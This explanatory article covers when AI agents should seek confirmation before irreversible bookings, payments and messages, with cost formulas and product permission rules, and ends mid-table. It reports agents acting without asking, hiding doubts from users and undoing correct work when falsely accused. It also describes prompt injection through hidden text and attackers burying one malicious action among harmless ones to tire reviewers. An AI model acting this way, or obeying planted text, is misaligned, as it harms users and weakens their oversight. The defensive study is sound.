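# Confirming irreversible actions by AI agents: bookings, cancellations, payments and messages

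## What makes an agent's action irreversible?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a booking service. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent similarly, as an AI system with tools that let it run code, call outside services and send messages. People now use agents to book travel, cancel reservations, make payments and write to colleagues. Some of these actions have results that nobody can undo. A person's decision to approve or reject such an action is most useful before it happens, and much of the work on agent safety concerns which actions should wait for that decision.

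A traveller with a seat on a morning flight tells an agent, "Move me to a later flight today and let my colleague know." The agent has to search for later flights, cancel the old booking, make a new one, pay for it and email the colleague. The search changes nothing at the airline, but the other four steps have effects that vary considerably in how easily the traveller could undo them.

### From proposal to effect

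A language model only produces text, so it cannot cancel a flight by itself. The software around the model, called the harness, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside service. Many harnesses make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools.

*Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, sets out the sequence. The harness first requests a list of tools from a server, the program that connects the agent to, in this case, the booking system. The list gives each tool's name, description and expected arguments. When the model reaches the cancellation, it writes a proposal with the tool's name and the order number. The harness sends this to the server as a tool call, the booking system cancels the seat, and the result goes back through the harness to the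 model, which picks its next step.

Until the service executes the call, the cancellation is only text, and the harness can discard it without consequence. The commitment point comes after the agent proposes an action and before the service executes it. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call at this stage, and that the harness show the arguments and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. It leaves the form of the interaction to whoever builds the harness. A server may also reply to a call with a request for more input before it completes the work, so the pause can come from the service too.

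Some services build a pause into their own interface. Duffel, a company that lets software book flights, splits a cancellation into two calls, as its *Cancelling an Order* explains. The first call creates a quote and leaves the order in place. The quote shows the refund (£90.80 in Duffel's example), whether the money returns to the original form of payment or becomes airline credit, and when the quote expires. The second call confirms the most recent quote and cancels the order. The natural time to ask the traveller for confirmation is between the two calls, because the refund is known and the seat is still booked.

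Other services offer no such gap. According to *Cancel reservations and insurance policies v3.2*, Booking.com's guide for developers, a single call cancels a hotel room, and a successful response means the reservation is already cancelled. An agent that wants to check the fee must therefore do so before making the call. For a car rental, the first response reports only that the request is in process, and the final status can take up to an hour to appear.

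### Degrees of reversibility

A side effect is a change that a tool call causes outside the agent. Calls that only retrieve information are reads, and calls that change something are writes. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effect with an acceptable amount of money, time or effort. What counts as acceptable is a matter of judgement, and researchers have drawn the line in several ways.

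The simplest scheme labels each tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) separates write tools, whose changes someone can correct later, from destructive tools, whose changes nobody can take back. But when one cancellation tool handles both flexible and non-refundable tickets, a single label can't fit every call. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, instead look at each call and its circumstances. They set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the party who acted has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. If a condition fails, the remaining option is often compensation, a second action that offsets the first without erasing the fact that it happened.

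Six actions from the traveller's day, or close to it, show how much the answer varies:

| Action | What can come back | Cost | Deadline | Who can bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a draft email | The earlier text, if the program kept a copy | None | Before someone sends it | The traveller or the agent |
| Booking a refundable room | The full price | None at first, then a fee | A time in the booking's terms | The agent, through the booking service |
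| Buying a non-refundable fare | Little or none of the price | Up to the whole fare | No free period in the fare's own terms | The airline, if it agrees or the law requires it |
| Cancelling the last seat on a flight | Perhaps a refund, perhaps not the seat | A new fare, if a seat remains | Before another buyer takes it | The airline, while the seat is free |
| Charging a card, then refunding it | The money | Delay and a lasting record | The seller's refund period | The seller |
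| Sending a message that someone has read | Nothing of what the reader learned | A correction or an apology | Before the reader opens it | Nobody |

Whether an unsaved draft can be recovered after its browser tab is closed depends on the browser and the type of text field. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored text in plain form fields, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

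Whether a room booking can be cancelled for free can depend on when the agent cancels it. Booking.com's guide gives an example in which cancellation is free until the start of 2 November 2026 and costs 186.87 in the traveller's currency after that. The same call would be free a minute before midnight and incur the fee a minute after. The agent can ask the property to waive the fee, but the property can refuse.

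When a traveller cancels a flight, Virgin Atlantic's *Voluntary Cancellation Flow* computes the difference due as the new order's price, minus the old order's price, plus the change penalty. The new price is zero in a cancellation, so a £200 ticket with a £150 penalty would give 0 − 200 + 150 = −50, which means the traveller gets £50 back. With a £200 penalty, the traveller would get nothing back. Duffel notes in its published code that the refund may be 0.00 on a non-refundable fare, and that the amount may be unknown beforehand if the airline supplies no quote, in which case the traveller would have to agree to cancel without knowing how much they would get back.

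Cancelling the last seat on a flight can be irreversible even when the fare is fully refundable, because someone else can buy the seat. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, describe agents that cancelled a flight first and then found no suitable replacement. This left the user with neither booking, even if the refund was paid in full.

A refund does not undo a mistaken charge either. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counts a double payment as a failure even when the agent later returns the money, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The cardholder may have been short of money before the refund arrived.

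The sources disagree about whether sending a message is irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Li marks sending mail as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in their highest class, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. How much a correction helps depends largely on what the message contained. A second email repairs nearly all the damage if the agent told the colleague the wrong arrival time, but none of it if the agent forwarded a medical reason for the change of plan.

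Undoing an action can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after a colleague had added a paragraph to it, the restoration deleted the colleague's work in every trial. A more careful method merged the two versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the paragraph, but it had to stop and leave the file alone when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line. Similarly, if the traveller had arranged a taxi and a dinner around the later flight, restoring the old booking would disrupt both.

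In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) score these gradations from 0 to 1. A step with an exact inverse scores w, the annotator's confidence in that inverse. A step that allows only compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee. A step with an irreversible or external effect scores 0. A sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step. If an annotator sets w at 1 and the loss from cancelling at 0.3, the cancellation scores 0.7. That is below the threshold of 0.80 that Kang and colleagues used, so their system would block it. Adding the email to the colleague reduces the whole plan's score to 0. People choose these weights by hand, and the score measures only how recoverable they judge a step to be, not how much harm it would do or whether the user wanted it.

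A more capable model does not make an action easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's wishes, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation, and that after an irreversible one, no algorithm can fully satisfy those wishes. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means in practice that making the flight change easier to reverse requires changing the tools or the order of the steps, for instance by finding the new seat before releasing the old one.

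A harness rarely has all this information before a call. A Model Context Protocol blog post on tool annotations (2026) describes four hints that a server can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches outside parties. Without hints, the standard's defaults are the worst case for all four. No hint covers an action that the user can reverse for a fee, and a harness should not rely on any of the hints unless it trusts the server. More detailed labels can be hard to assign consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools, and when one of them reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. Some differences came from unstated assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders would have seen the change.

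Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic estimates that they made up 0.8 per cent of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its models, and gives an email to a customer as an example. The company's own model, Claude, classified the calls, nearly half of which were for software engineering. Counting individual calls can also understate the risk. If an agent makes twenty searches and one cancellation, less than 5 per cent of its calls are irreversible, but the cancellation may still leave the traveller stranded.

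### Questions, confirmations, sign-offs and notices

Product descriptions tend to lump together the different ways an agent can involve a person. A clarifying question asks for information the agent needs, such as "Do you want the 16:10 or the 18:40?" In a confirmation, the user the agent acts for explicitly agrees to a specific proposed action, for example by answering yes to "Cancel the morning seat for a refund of £90.80 and buy the 16:10 for £140?" A traveller who answers "the 16:10" to the first question has picked a flight but has not yet agreed to a price or to losing the old seat.

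*Designing for Doubt* (2026) separates clarifying a request from seeking approval for it. In its example, a user tells an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus. Two employees match the name and the user has given no reason for the payment, so a checkpoint blocks the call and lists the missing fields. Once it is clear which Sarah the user meant, a separate checkpoint checks the conversation for explicit approval, finds none and blocks the call again. Anthropic also counts these stops separately in Claude Code, its programming agent. Of the times the agent stopped itself, 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11 per cent were to seek approval.

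Human sign-off is approval by a responsible person other than the user. If the traveller's employer caps fares, a travel manager has to decide whether the agent may buy a ticket above the cap, even if the traveller has already agreed. The person signing off can also have information that the user can't get. In Li's test environment, for example, an operator can look up what happened to a request that returned an error.

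A notice sent after an action informs the user but doesn't request approval. Booking.com's guide places this notice last, after the cancellation has gone through, and suggests including any fees, refunds and deadlines. The notice's usefulness depends on whether the user can still do something about the action. Waghmare and Sufi therefore suggest "act, then notify" only for actions that the agent can reverse exactly. They suggest asking or working within a pre-approved budget for compensable actions, and asking each time for actions that are hard to recover. They rule out irreversible actions without explicit authorisation.

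An agent can also recheck facts without asking anyone. *CASEL* (2026), a method for choosing how an agent should proceed, treats clarifying, verifying and approving as different responses, and reserves approval for compensable and irreversible actions. If it is unclear whether the 16:10 still has seats, a new search answers the question better than the traveller could.

### Wrong actions, repeated actions and planted instructions

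An agent may take the wrong action, such as cancelling the return leg instead of the outbound one, or giving up the old seat before finding a new one. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on simulated tasks, some of which contained a reason to stop. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before flagging contradictory instructions about the rebooking. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool result had already shown it. Such errors should be caught before the commitment point, through a better check or confirmation from someone who knows what the traveller wanted.

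The agent may also repeat a correct action. For example, it sends the payment for the 16:10 flight, the connection times out, and it sends the payment again. Li points out that a timeout looks the same to the agent whether the request never took effect, took effect without the reply getting through, or is still in progress. Asking the traveller beforehand does not prevent a double payment, because the traveller wanted the purchase and approved it. An idempotency key helps by identifying the request, so that the service can recognise a repeat and execute the request at most once. The key does not prevent the agent from buying a ticket for the wrong flight.

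Somebody else can also cause the action, by planting text in a web page or email that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, and cites a demonstration in which researchers hid an instruction in the description of a calendar event. The danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, encounters untrusted text and can send messages out, as the traveller's agent can. An idempotency key does not help, because the attacker needs the message to go out only once. As a defence, the harness can block outgoing messages after the agent has read untrusted text, or require approval for each one. The traveller needs to see the actual recipient and content before approving a message, because a summary written by the manipulated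 agent may leave out what is wrong.

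## When is it worth stopping to ask?

An agent that never asks for confirmation will eventually cancel the wrong flight, but asking before every step wastes the user's time. An agent can decide when to ask by comparing the time a question would take from the user with the loss it would prevent on average.

Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, in the sense that the user would reject it if they knew the relevant facts. L is the loss that remains after any undo, q is the chance that the person catches the error when the agent asks, and c is the cost of the interruption. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the person still misses some errors, so the expected cost is p × (1 − q) × L + c. Asking is cheaper when

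p × q × L > c

Researchers have derived this condition in several forms. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so q is 1. The agent should hand over the decision whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for imperfect reviewers. Under its condition, review is worthwhile if the chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an item is still wrong after review. If reviewers only ever remove errors, r equals p × (1 − q) and this is the same as the condition above. But reviewers can also introduce errors. If an agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time and a hurried clerk's review leaves 3 per cent of items wrong, review does harm however high the stakes.

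With a simple yes or no, the equivalent mistake is to refuse a correct action. Let f be the chance of a wrongful refusal and B the value it destroys, for instance because the fare rises before the user notices. The condition becomes

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

### A worked example

Suppose that p is 2 per cent, q is 0.6 and c is $0.50. These figures are illustrative. Fifty cents is one minute of a person's time at $30 an hour, and *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, also calculates the cost of human review as time multiplied by an hourly rate. The value of q is close to an experimental result in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who decided on each action separately approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, leaving about 60 per cent unapproved.

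Asking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds 0.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $42. The agent can therefore book a table with a $10 no-show fee without asking, but should get approval before buying a $900 non-refundable fare. The last column of the table shows the effect if frequent prompts tire the person and halve q.

| Action | L | Loss a question prevents, q = 0.6 | Loss a question prevents, q = 0.3 |
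|---|---|---|---|
| Table with a no-show fee | $10 | $0.12 | $0.06 |
| Ticket with a change fee | $60 | $0.72 | $0.36 |
| Non-refundable fare | $900 | $10.80 | $5.40 |

The threshold for asking rises if users sometimes refuse correct actions. If the user refuses 1 per cent of correct actions and each refusal costs $30, the threshold goes from $42 to about $66, so the $900 fare still requires confirmation.

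L is often quite different from the price. A $900 ticket that the airline will refund for a $25 fee has an L of about $25 while the refund is available, so it falls below the threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which may not be, though the two errors may be equally likely. L can also exceed the price. *Designing for Doubt* points out that an early irreversible step limits the corrections available later, so its L includes the losses that follow from it. For example, booking the wrong flight may lead to booking the wrong hotel and taxi.

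An uncaught error can lead to more lost time and money as the agent builds on it, which is a reason to ask early in a long task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) modelled where to place confirmations to minimise the time users spend checking, diagnosing, correcting and redoing an agent's work. Completion time fell by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred confirmations during the task to a single one at the end. The model minimises time rather than financial loss.

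### Why trivial questions are expensive

If q falls to 0.3, the threshold doubles to about $83. The $60 change fee is then too small to justify a question, even though the ticket is just as likely to be wrong. More seriously, a question about the $900 fare prevents half as much loss as before.

Suppose that ten questions about $10 fees cause this decline. They cost $5 of the user's time and prevent at most $1.20 of losses. They also reduce the protection from asking about the fare by $5.40. An agent that asks about minor matters therefore leaves its user less safe when the stakes are high, because both kinds of question draw on the same person's attention.

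People do appear to cut corners in this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey in which 42.1 per cent of software practitioners said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. The argument depends heavily on how fast q falls. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 reviews and 125 actions, referring every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. The best policy referred 64 per cent of actions and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through.

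Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no people took part. When he left fatigue out and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to refer nearly everything. So the choice between asking about everything and asking selectively depends largely on that assumed curve. An attacker could also exploit the curve by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40 per cent chance of success against a system that referred most routine actions, and no chance against one that referred about a quarter of them.

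The cost c also varies. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) assigns each question a cost of one unit, plus up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have done without it. On this scale, asking a customer to confirm their only order has a higher cost than proposing a replacement that only the customer can approve. Across eight models and four kinds of customer-service task, limiting the agent to between one and three questions reduced this cost by 36 to 73 per cent and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task reward. The customers were simulated, and the limit did not apply to mandatory confirmations. The result supports cutting avoidable questions, but doesn't show that an agent can safely drop the confirmation before a payment.

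If several agents work for one person, a question from one of them also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, to answering and to each period that a task remains unfinished. It shows that no ranking based on each task alone gives the best order for the questions. A traveller's agent may have a good reason to ask about seat preference, but if the question holds up another agent's query about an expiring fare, that delay also counts against asking.

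### Act, ask or do nothing

The idea of spending time or money to reduce uncertainty before a decision is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966 on the value of information. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to software that acts on a user's behalf. Its example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in the details, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

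Horvitz assigned each combination of action and intention a value between 0 and 1. An option's expected value is the average of its value if the user wants the service and its value if they don't, weighted by the probability of each. The program picks the option with the highest expected value. Horvitz gave no general set of numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

| Option | User wants an appointment | User does not |
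|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the probability that the user wants the appointment is P, acting is worth 0.4 + 0.6P, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1P and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8P. Doing nothing is best when P is below about 22 per cent, asking is best between 22 and 80 per cent, and acting is best above that. If an unwanted action became harder to undo, so that its value fell from 0.4 to 0, the threshold for acting would rise to 89 per cent. Horvitz noted that the thresholds also depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted action is worse for a user deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, while a rushed user loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers it.

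With a booking agent, unlike LookOut, the user has usually already asked for something, and the doubt is about the details. Otherwise the structure carries over well. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent scores each possible question by estimating how much the answer would improve its next decision, then subtracting a penalty for asking. It asks the user the highest-scoring question, or acts if no question scores above zero. A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. People may make a similar trade-off in conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models their choice between acting and asking by the regret they would expect from acting on a misunderstanding.

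Horvitz also favoured having a system do less when it was unsure. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the user to choose. An AI travel agent can prepare a booking up to the payment page, or leave an email as a draft.

### Consent and veto

If the user of LookOut ignored its question, the program eventually withdrew without acting. Other systems go ahead if the user doesn't answer. Researchers on automation distinguish these two designs using a ten-level scale, originally by Sheridan and Verplank. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a machine acting alone. At level five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the machine carries it out. At level seven, the machine acts first and then informs the person.

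Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that a system can have a different level of automation at each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The flight agent can therefore search and compare fares with almost no supervision but still need consent to buy. Critics object that the scale treats automation and human control as opposites, when a well-designed tool might increase both. The scale also doesn't show whether the person understood what they approved.

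The difference between consent and veto is largest when users don't check their phones. Suppose a user sees half of all messages in time and catches 60 per cent of the errors in those. If the agent needs consent to act, the system stops 80 per cent of wrong actions (the 50 per cent the user didn't see in time, plus 60 per cent of the rest), but it also delays half of the correct ones. If the agent acts unless the user vetoes it, correct actions go ahead, but the system stops only 30 per cent of wrong ones. A veto therefore suits actions that are easy to correct, and consent suits irreversible ones.

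Acting first and informing the user later works only if the notice arrives. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, consider this legitimate if the agent discloses its doubt while the user can still undo the action. They tested 13 agents that were able to reverse their own changes, using tasks where a search displayed one matching record and mentioned a second. Of the 12 agents that acted, 11 disclosed the doubt to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. It would be safer for the harness to send the notice automatically.

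### Cases that strain the comparison

An embarrassing message has no price, but the user can still estimate how much they would pay to avoid sending one. With the figures above, the agent should ask for confirmation when that amount is more than $42. The average loss matters more than the typical one. If 99 out of 100 misdirected emails cost $5 in awkwardness and one costs $10,000, the average loss is about $105, so the agent should ask. The tests in *AGENTABSTAIN* don't put a price on mistakes. An agent passes if it declines or seeks confirmation before an irreversible action with serious financial, reputational, medical or legal consequences.

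Judgements of what is serious vary, however. Turan had a language model label 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer marked 87 as safe and the cautious one marked 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The reviewers were artificial, but the result gives some reason to let users set L when the loss is theirs.

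Agents should have less freedom to act without asking when the loss falls on someone else. If an agent mistakenly cancels a restaurant table for twelve, the user may owe nothing while the restaurant loses $400. An agent that counted only the user's loss would never ask, even though asking is clearly worthwhile if it also counts the restaurant's, preventing $4.80 of loss on average. Asking won't change the outcome, though, if the user wants the cancellation and doesn't care about the restaurant.

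Small actions can also add up. Suppose an agent makes 200 charges of $10, each below the threshold. If the errors are independent, the expected loss is $40, and asking about every charge would cost $100 to prevent $24 of it, so the agent is right not to ask. But if the agent has misread the budget, all 200 charges may be wrong for the same reason. If there is a 2 per cent chance of that, a single question about the whole batch prevents $24 of expected loss for fifty cents. A running total accounts for this risk better than a limit on each payment. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a related mechanism for purchasing agents, in which a pattern of narrow margins or near-breaches of confidentiality over a quarter reduces the size of commitment that an agent can make alone.

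When an action is urgent, the agent must also count the cost of waiting for a reply. Asking about the $900 fare prevents an expected loss of $10.80. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the seat sells before the user replies, and the next one costs $300 more, waiting costs about $15 on average, so the agent should buy now if it has permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to language-model agents, rules out acting when authorisation is unknown, whatever the expected benefit, but allows the agent to request it. It is often better to ask sooner. Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, because the person can answer while that work continues. For example, the traveller could agree at the start of the search to any direct flight under $900. The agent should also be suspicious of claims of urgency in an email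 or web page, since an attacker may have written them.

The hardest quantity to obtain is usually p, but sometimes a rough value is enough. For the $900 fare, asking is worthwhile if p is above 0.09 per cent, or about one purchase in 1,080, and few people would claim that their agent is more reliable than that. For the $10 fee, p would have to exceed 8.3 per cent. Cases between these extremes need a more careful estimate, and *Act or Escalate?* shows that a consistent bias in the agent's estimate, in either direction, raises the expected cost.

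The wording of a prompt can introduce such a bias. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), language models reviewed code and estimated the probability that it was correct. All four reviewers' estimates led to worse decisions when the prompt treated one kind of error as ten times as bad as the other than when it treated both as equally bad. A designer can avoid the problem by getting the estimate first and having separate software account for how bad each error is, although the better method in this experiment still accepted no more than 2.25 per cent of the code.

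An agent also can't estimate what its tools don't show it. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight for Sophia Silva, among other tasks, when two reservations matched the name. When the search listed both, the 36 earlier agents in the study acted without asking in 20 per cent of runs. When it showed one and gave a count of two, the figure was 54 per cent. Three of the newest models never acted without asking in either case, but they did in 93 to 100 per cent of runs when the search returned only the first match, with nothing to indicate a second.

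With two equally likely reservations, p is 50 per cent and the threshold drops to $1.67, so the agent should ask about almost anything. A free lookup that lists every match would be even better. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent should look when a lookup can settle the doubt and ask when none can. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, though. In Wang and colleagues' model, if the records have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer and each search finds a recorded answer 60 per cent of the time, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8 per cent chance.

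### When someone else has to sign off

The user's confirmation is enough if the money or reputation at stake is theirs, they have the authority to decide, and they can recognise the likely errors. A traveller buying their own ticket meets all three conditions. Having a travel agency employee check the booking as well would add little, because they don't know which city the traveller meant.

A second person needs to approve an action when the user lacks the authority to approve it. In the purchasing example from *Agent-Native Applications*, the agent places routine reorders by itself but refers a multi-year exclusive contract above its limit to the procurement director, who sees the terms, the evidence about the supplier and the reason for the referral. Somebody also needs to consider the interests of the restaurant and other outsiders if the user won't. In a company, that may be a manager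 whose job includes protecting those interests.

Sign-off from a second person is also warranted when the user's check is too weak for the stakes. Suppose an agent is about to send an irreversible $20,000 deposit to a new supplier, and waiting a day would cost $50. If the chance of error (p) is 2 per cent and the user catches 60 per cent of errors (q = 0.6), a yes from the user reduces the chance of error to about 0.8 per cent. The expected loss is still $162, which is more than the cost of waiting, so it is better not to pay that day. If a colleague then phones the supplier on a number already on file, and this catches 95 per cent of the remaining errors, the expected loss falls to about $8 and the payment can go ahead. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a corresponding result for agents that verify remembered facts. When the possible loss is large enough, no answer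 from a weak check would justify acting, so the check is not worth running.

The colleague helps because they have a different source of information. Two people who read the same agent-written summary will probably miss the same error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, and that each referral have a named owner so that someone is accountable for the decision. It also recommends converting percentages into numbers of cases. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and refer 3 per cent of them, reviewers have 300 cases a day, which take ten hours at two minutes each.

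### Fixed rules or calculation

Many designers prefer a simple rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that irreversible actions, including deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, always warrant approval. This rule requires no estimate of p, and a user can remember it and notice when an agent breaks it. It also still works when the agent's judgement fails, as long as the harness enforces it.

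*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) provides some experimental support for this last advantage. It tested what agents do when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake, and many undid correct work. The researchers then had the harness block destructive calls until the agent cited evidence others could check or the user confirmed a second time. On the study's measure, unnecessary corrections fell by about 72 per cent, from 41.9 to 11.9, in tests with two models. The agents still admitted to some mistakes they had not made, but the admissions did much less damage. An agent that had calculated its own p would presumably have gone ahead, since it believed the accusation.

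The objection to fixed rules is that they ignore stakes. An agent that always asks before paying will ask about twenty $3 parking charges. Those questions cost $10 to prevent $0.72 of expected loss, and they will make the user less attentive when the $900 fare arrives. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* argues more generally that no single confidence threshold is best for items with different losses, review costs and reviewers. User-written rules aren't necessarily reliable either. Among the first 94 participants analysed in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, rules that people set in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions one by one.

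Much of this disagreement disappears if designers do the calculation beforehand and turn the result into a rule. Horvitz let LookOut's users set its thresholds directly, and observed that any such threshold implies values. With q at 0.6 and c at $0.50, a user who insists on confirming a $3 payment is acting as if the agent were wrong at least 28 per cent of the time, unless they also value knowing that no money leaves their account without their consent. That is reasonable, and users who want it should have a rule that every payment needs confirmation. For others, the harness could require confirmation for any payment above $40 and whenever unconfirmed payments total $40 in a week. A rule without exceptions better suits payments to new recipients and messages containing private data, because the loss is hard to price and the agent's estimate of p is least reliable when someone is trying to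 deceive it.

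## What do today's agents ask permission for?

Developers have to decide when an agent should ask for permission without knowing who will use it or what it will book. The AI companies OpenAI and Mistral let their agents do much of the preparation alone but have them ask before they delete or send something. Products differ in how far the user can relax these rules and in what happens if the model fails to ask.

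### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could cause and how easily someone could reverse the result. Operator had to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. On sensitive sites, such as email services, it ran in a "watch mode" that paused the work whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI trained it to refuse the riskiest tasks, including bank transactions and share trading.

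Watch mode helps with mistakes that a confirmation at the last step can miss. For example, an agent working in someone's inbox may paste private information into a form long before it reaches a send button. But an agent saves users little time if they have to watch it work.

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes a copy of the agent's written instructions that Johann Rehberger obtained. Operator had to ask the user before the final step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, appointments, deletions and messages, but not before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart. A traveller would therefore see one question per booking, which helps to keep their attention for the payment.

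ChatGPT agent took over Operator's functions in July 2025 and kept its confirmations and watch mode. OpenAI also trained it to refuse gambling, purchases of regulated goods and transfers between financial accounts, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI has since withdrawn this agent too, and the help page *ChatGPT agent* recommends ChatGPT Work for longer tasks.

### The rules in current products

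ChatGPT Work can use a browser on a remote computer, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent asks in the chat before any action that could be hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. If the user is away, the task waits for their consent, so a fare may expire overnight. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app follows a similar rule, and OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists purchases, deletions and sharing personal information among the actions that need the user's approval.

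Access to a website is a separate permission in ChatGPT. The user can review every new site, let ChatGPT check addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow all sites, which OpenAI advises against. ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before a purchase on an airline's site that the user has allowed. This is sensible because a traveller who lets an agent look at fares has not agreed to buy a ticket.

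ChatGPT can also act through connected apps, such as a mail account, and may choose an app over the browser when the app can do the job directly. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for these apps. "Always ask" requires approval even for reading. "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes. Under "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT approves minor actions automatically and either asks about riskier ones or refuses them. "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts. OpenAI considers an action riskier if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an invitation, editing a record and making a purchase.

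ChatGPT may follow different rules for the same purchase depending on how it makes it. It asks before paying in the cloud browser, but may pay without an additional prompt through a shopping app set to "Allow all actions". OpenAI limits this risk by leaving that option out of the standard account-wide menu, so the user has to choose it for a particular app or account. Some sensitive actions still go through a safety review regardless of the setting.

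An approval prompt can also let the user turn off future prompts. Depending on the app, the user may see "Allow once" beside "Always allow", which permits supported future actions without asking again. A person who only wants to send one email can therefore approve it and give up later confirmations in a single click. OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" for actions that need additional safety review or to members of employer-managed workspaces.

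In those workspaces an administrator sets the defaults. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* distinguishes action controls, which determine what an app can do, from permissions, which determine when ChatGPT asks before acting. An employer could let an agent read a calendar but not delete events, so there would be no deletions to confirm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise treat "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs, and human oversight as separate principles. The administrator can also set some apps to "Never ask", so the employee whose account the agent uses may not have made the decision to go without prompts.

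Mistral's Work agent follows a simpler rule. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, it stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This is easy to understand, but it treats adding a harmless calendar entry the same as emailing a customer.

| Product | Acts without asking | Asks first | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (2025, withdrawn) | Adding items to a cart | Purchases, appointments, deletions, messages | Bank transactions, share trading |
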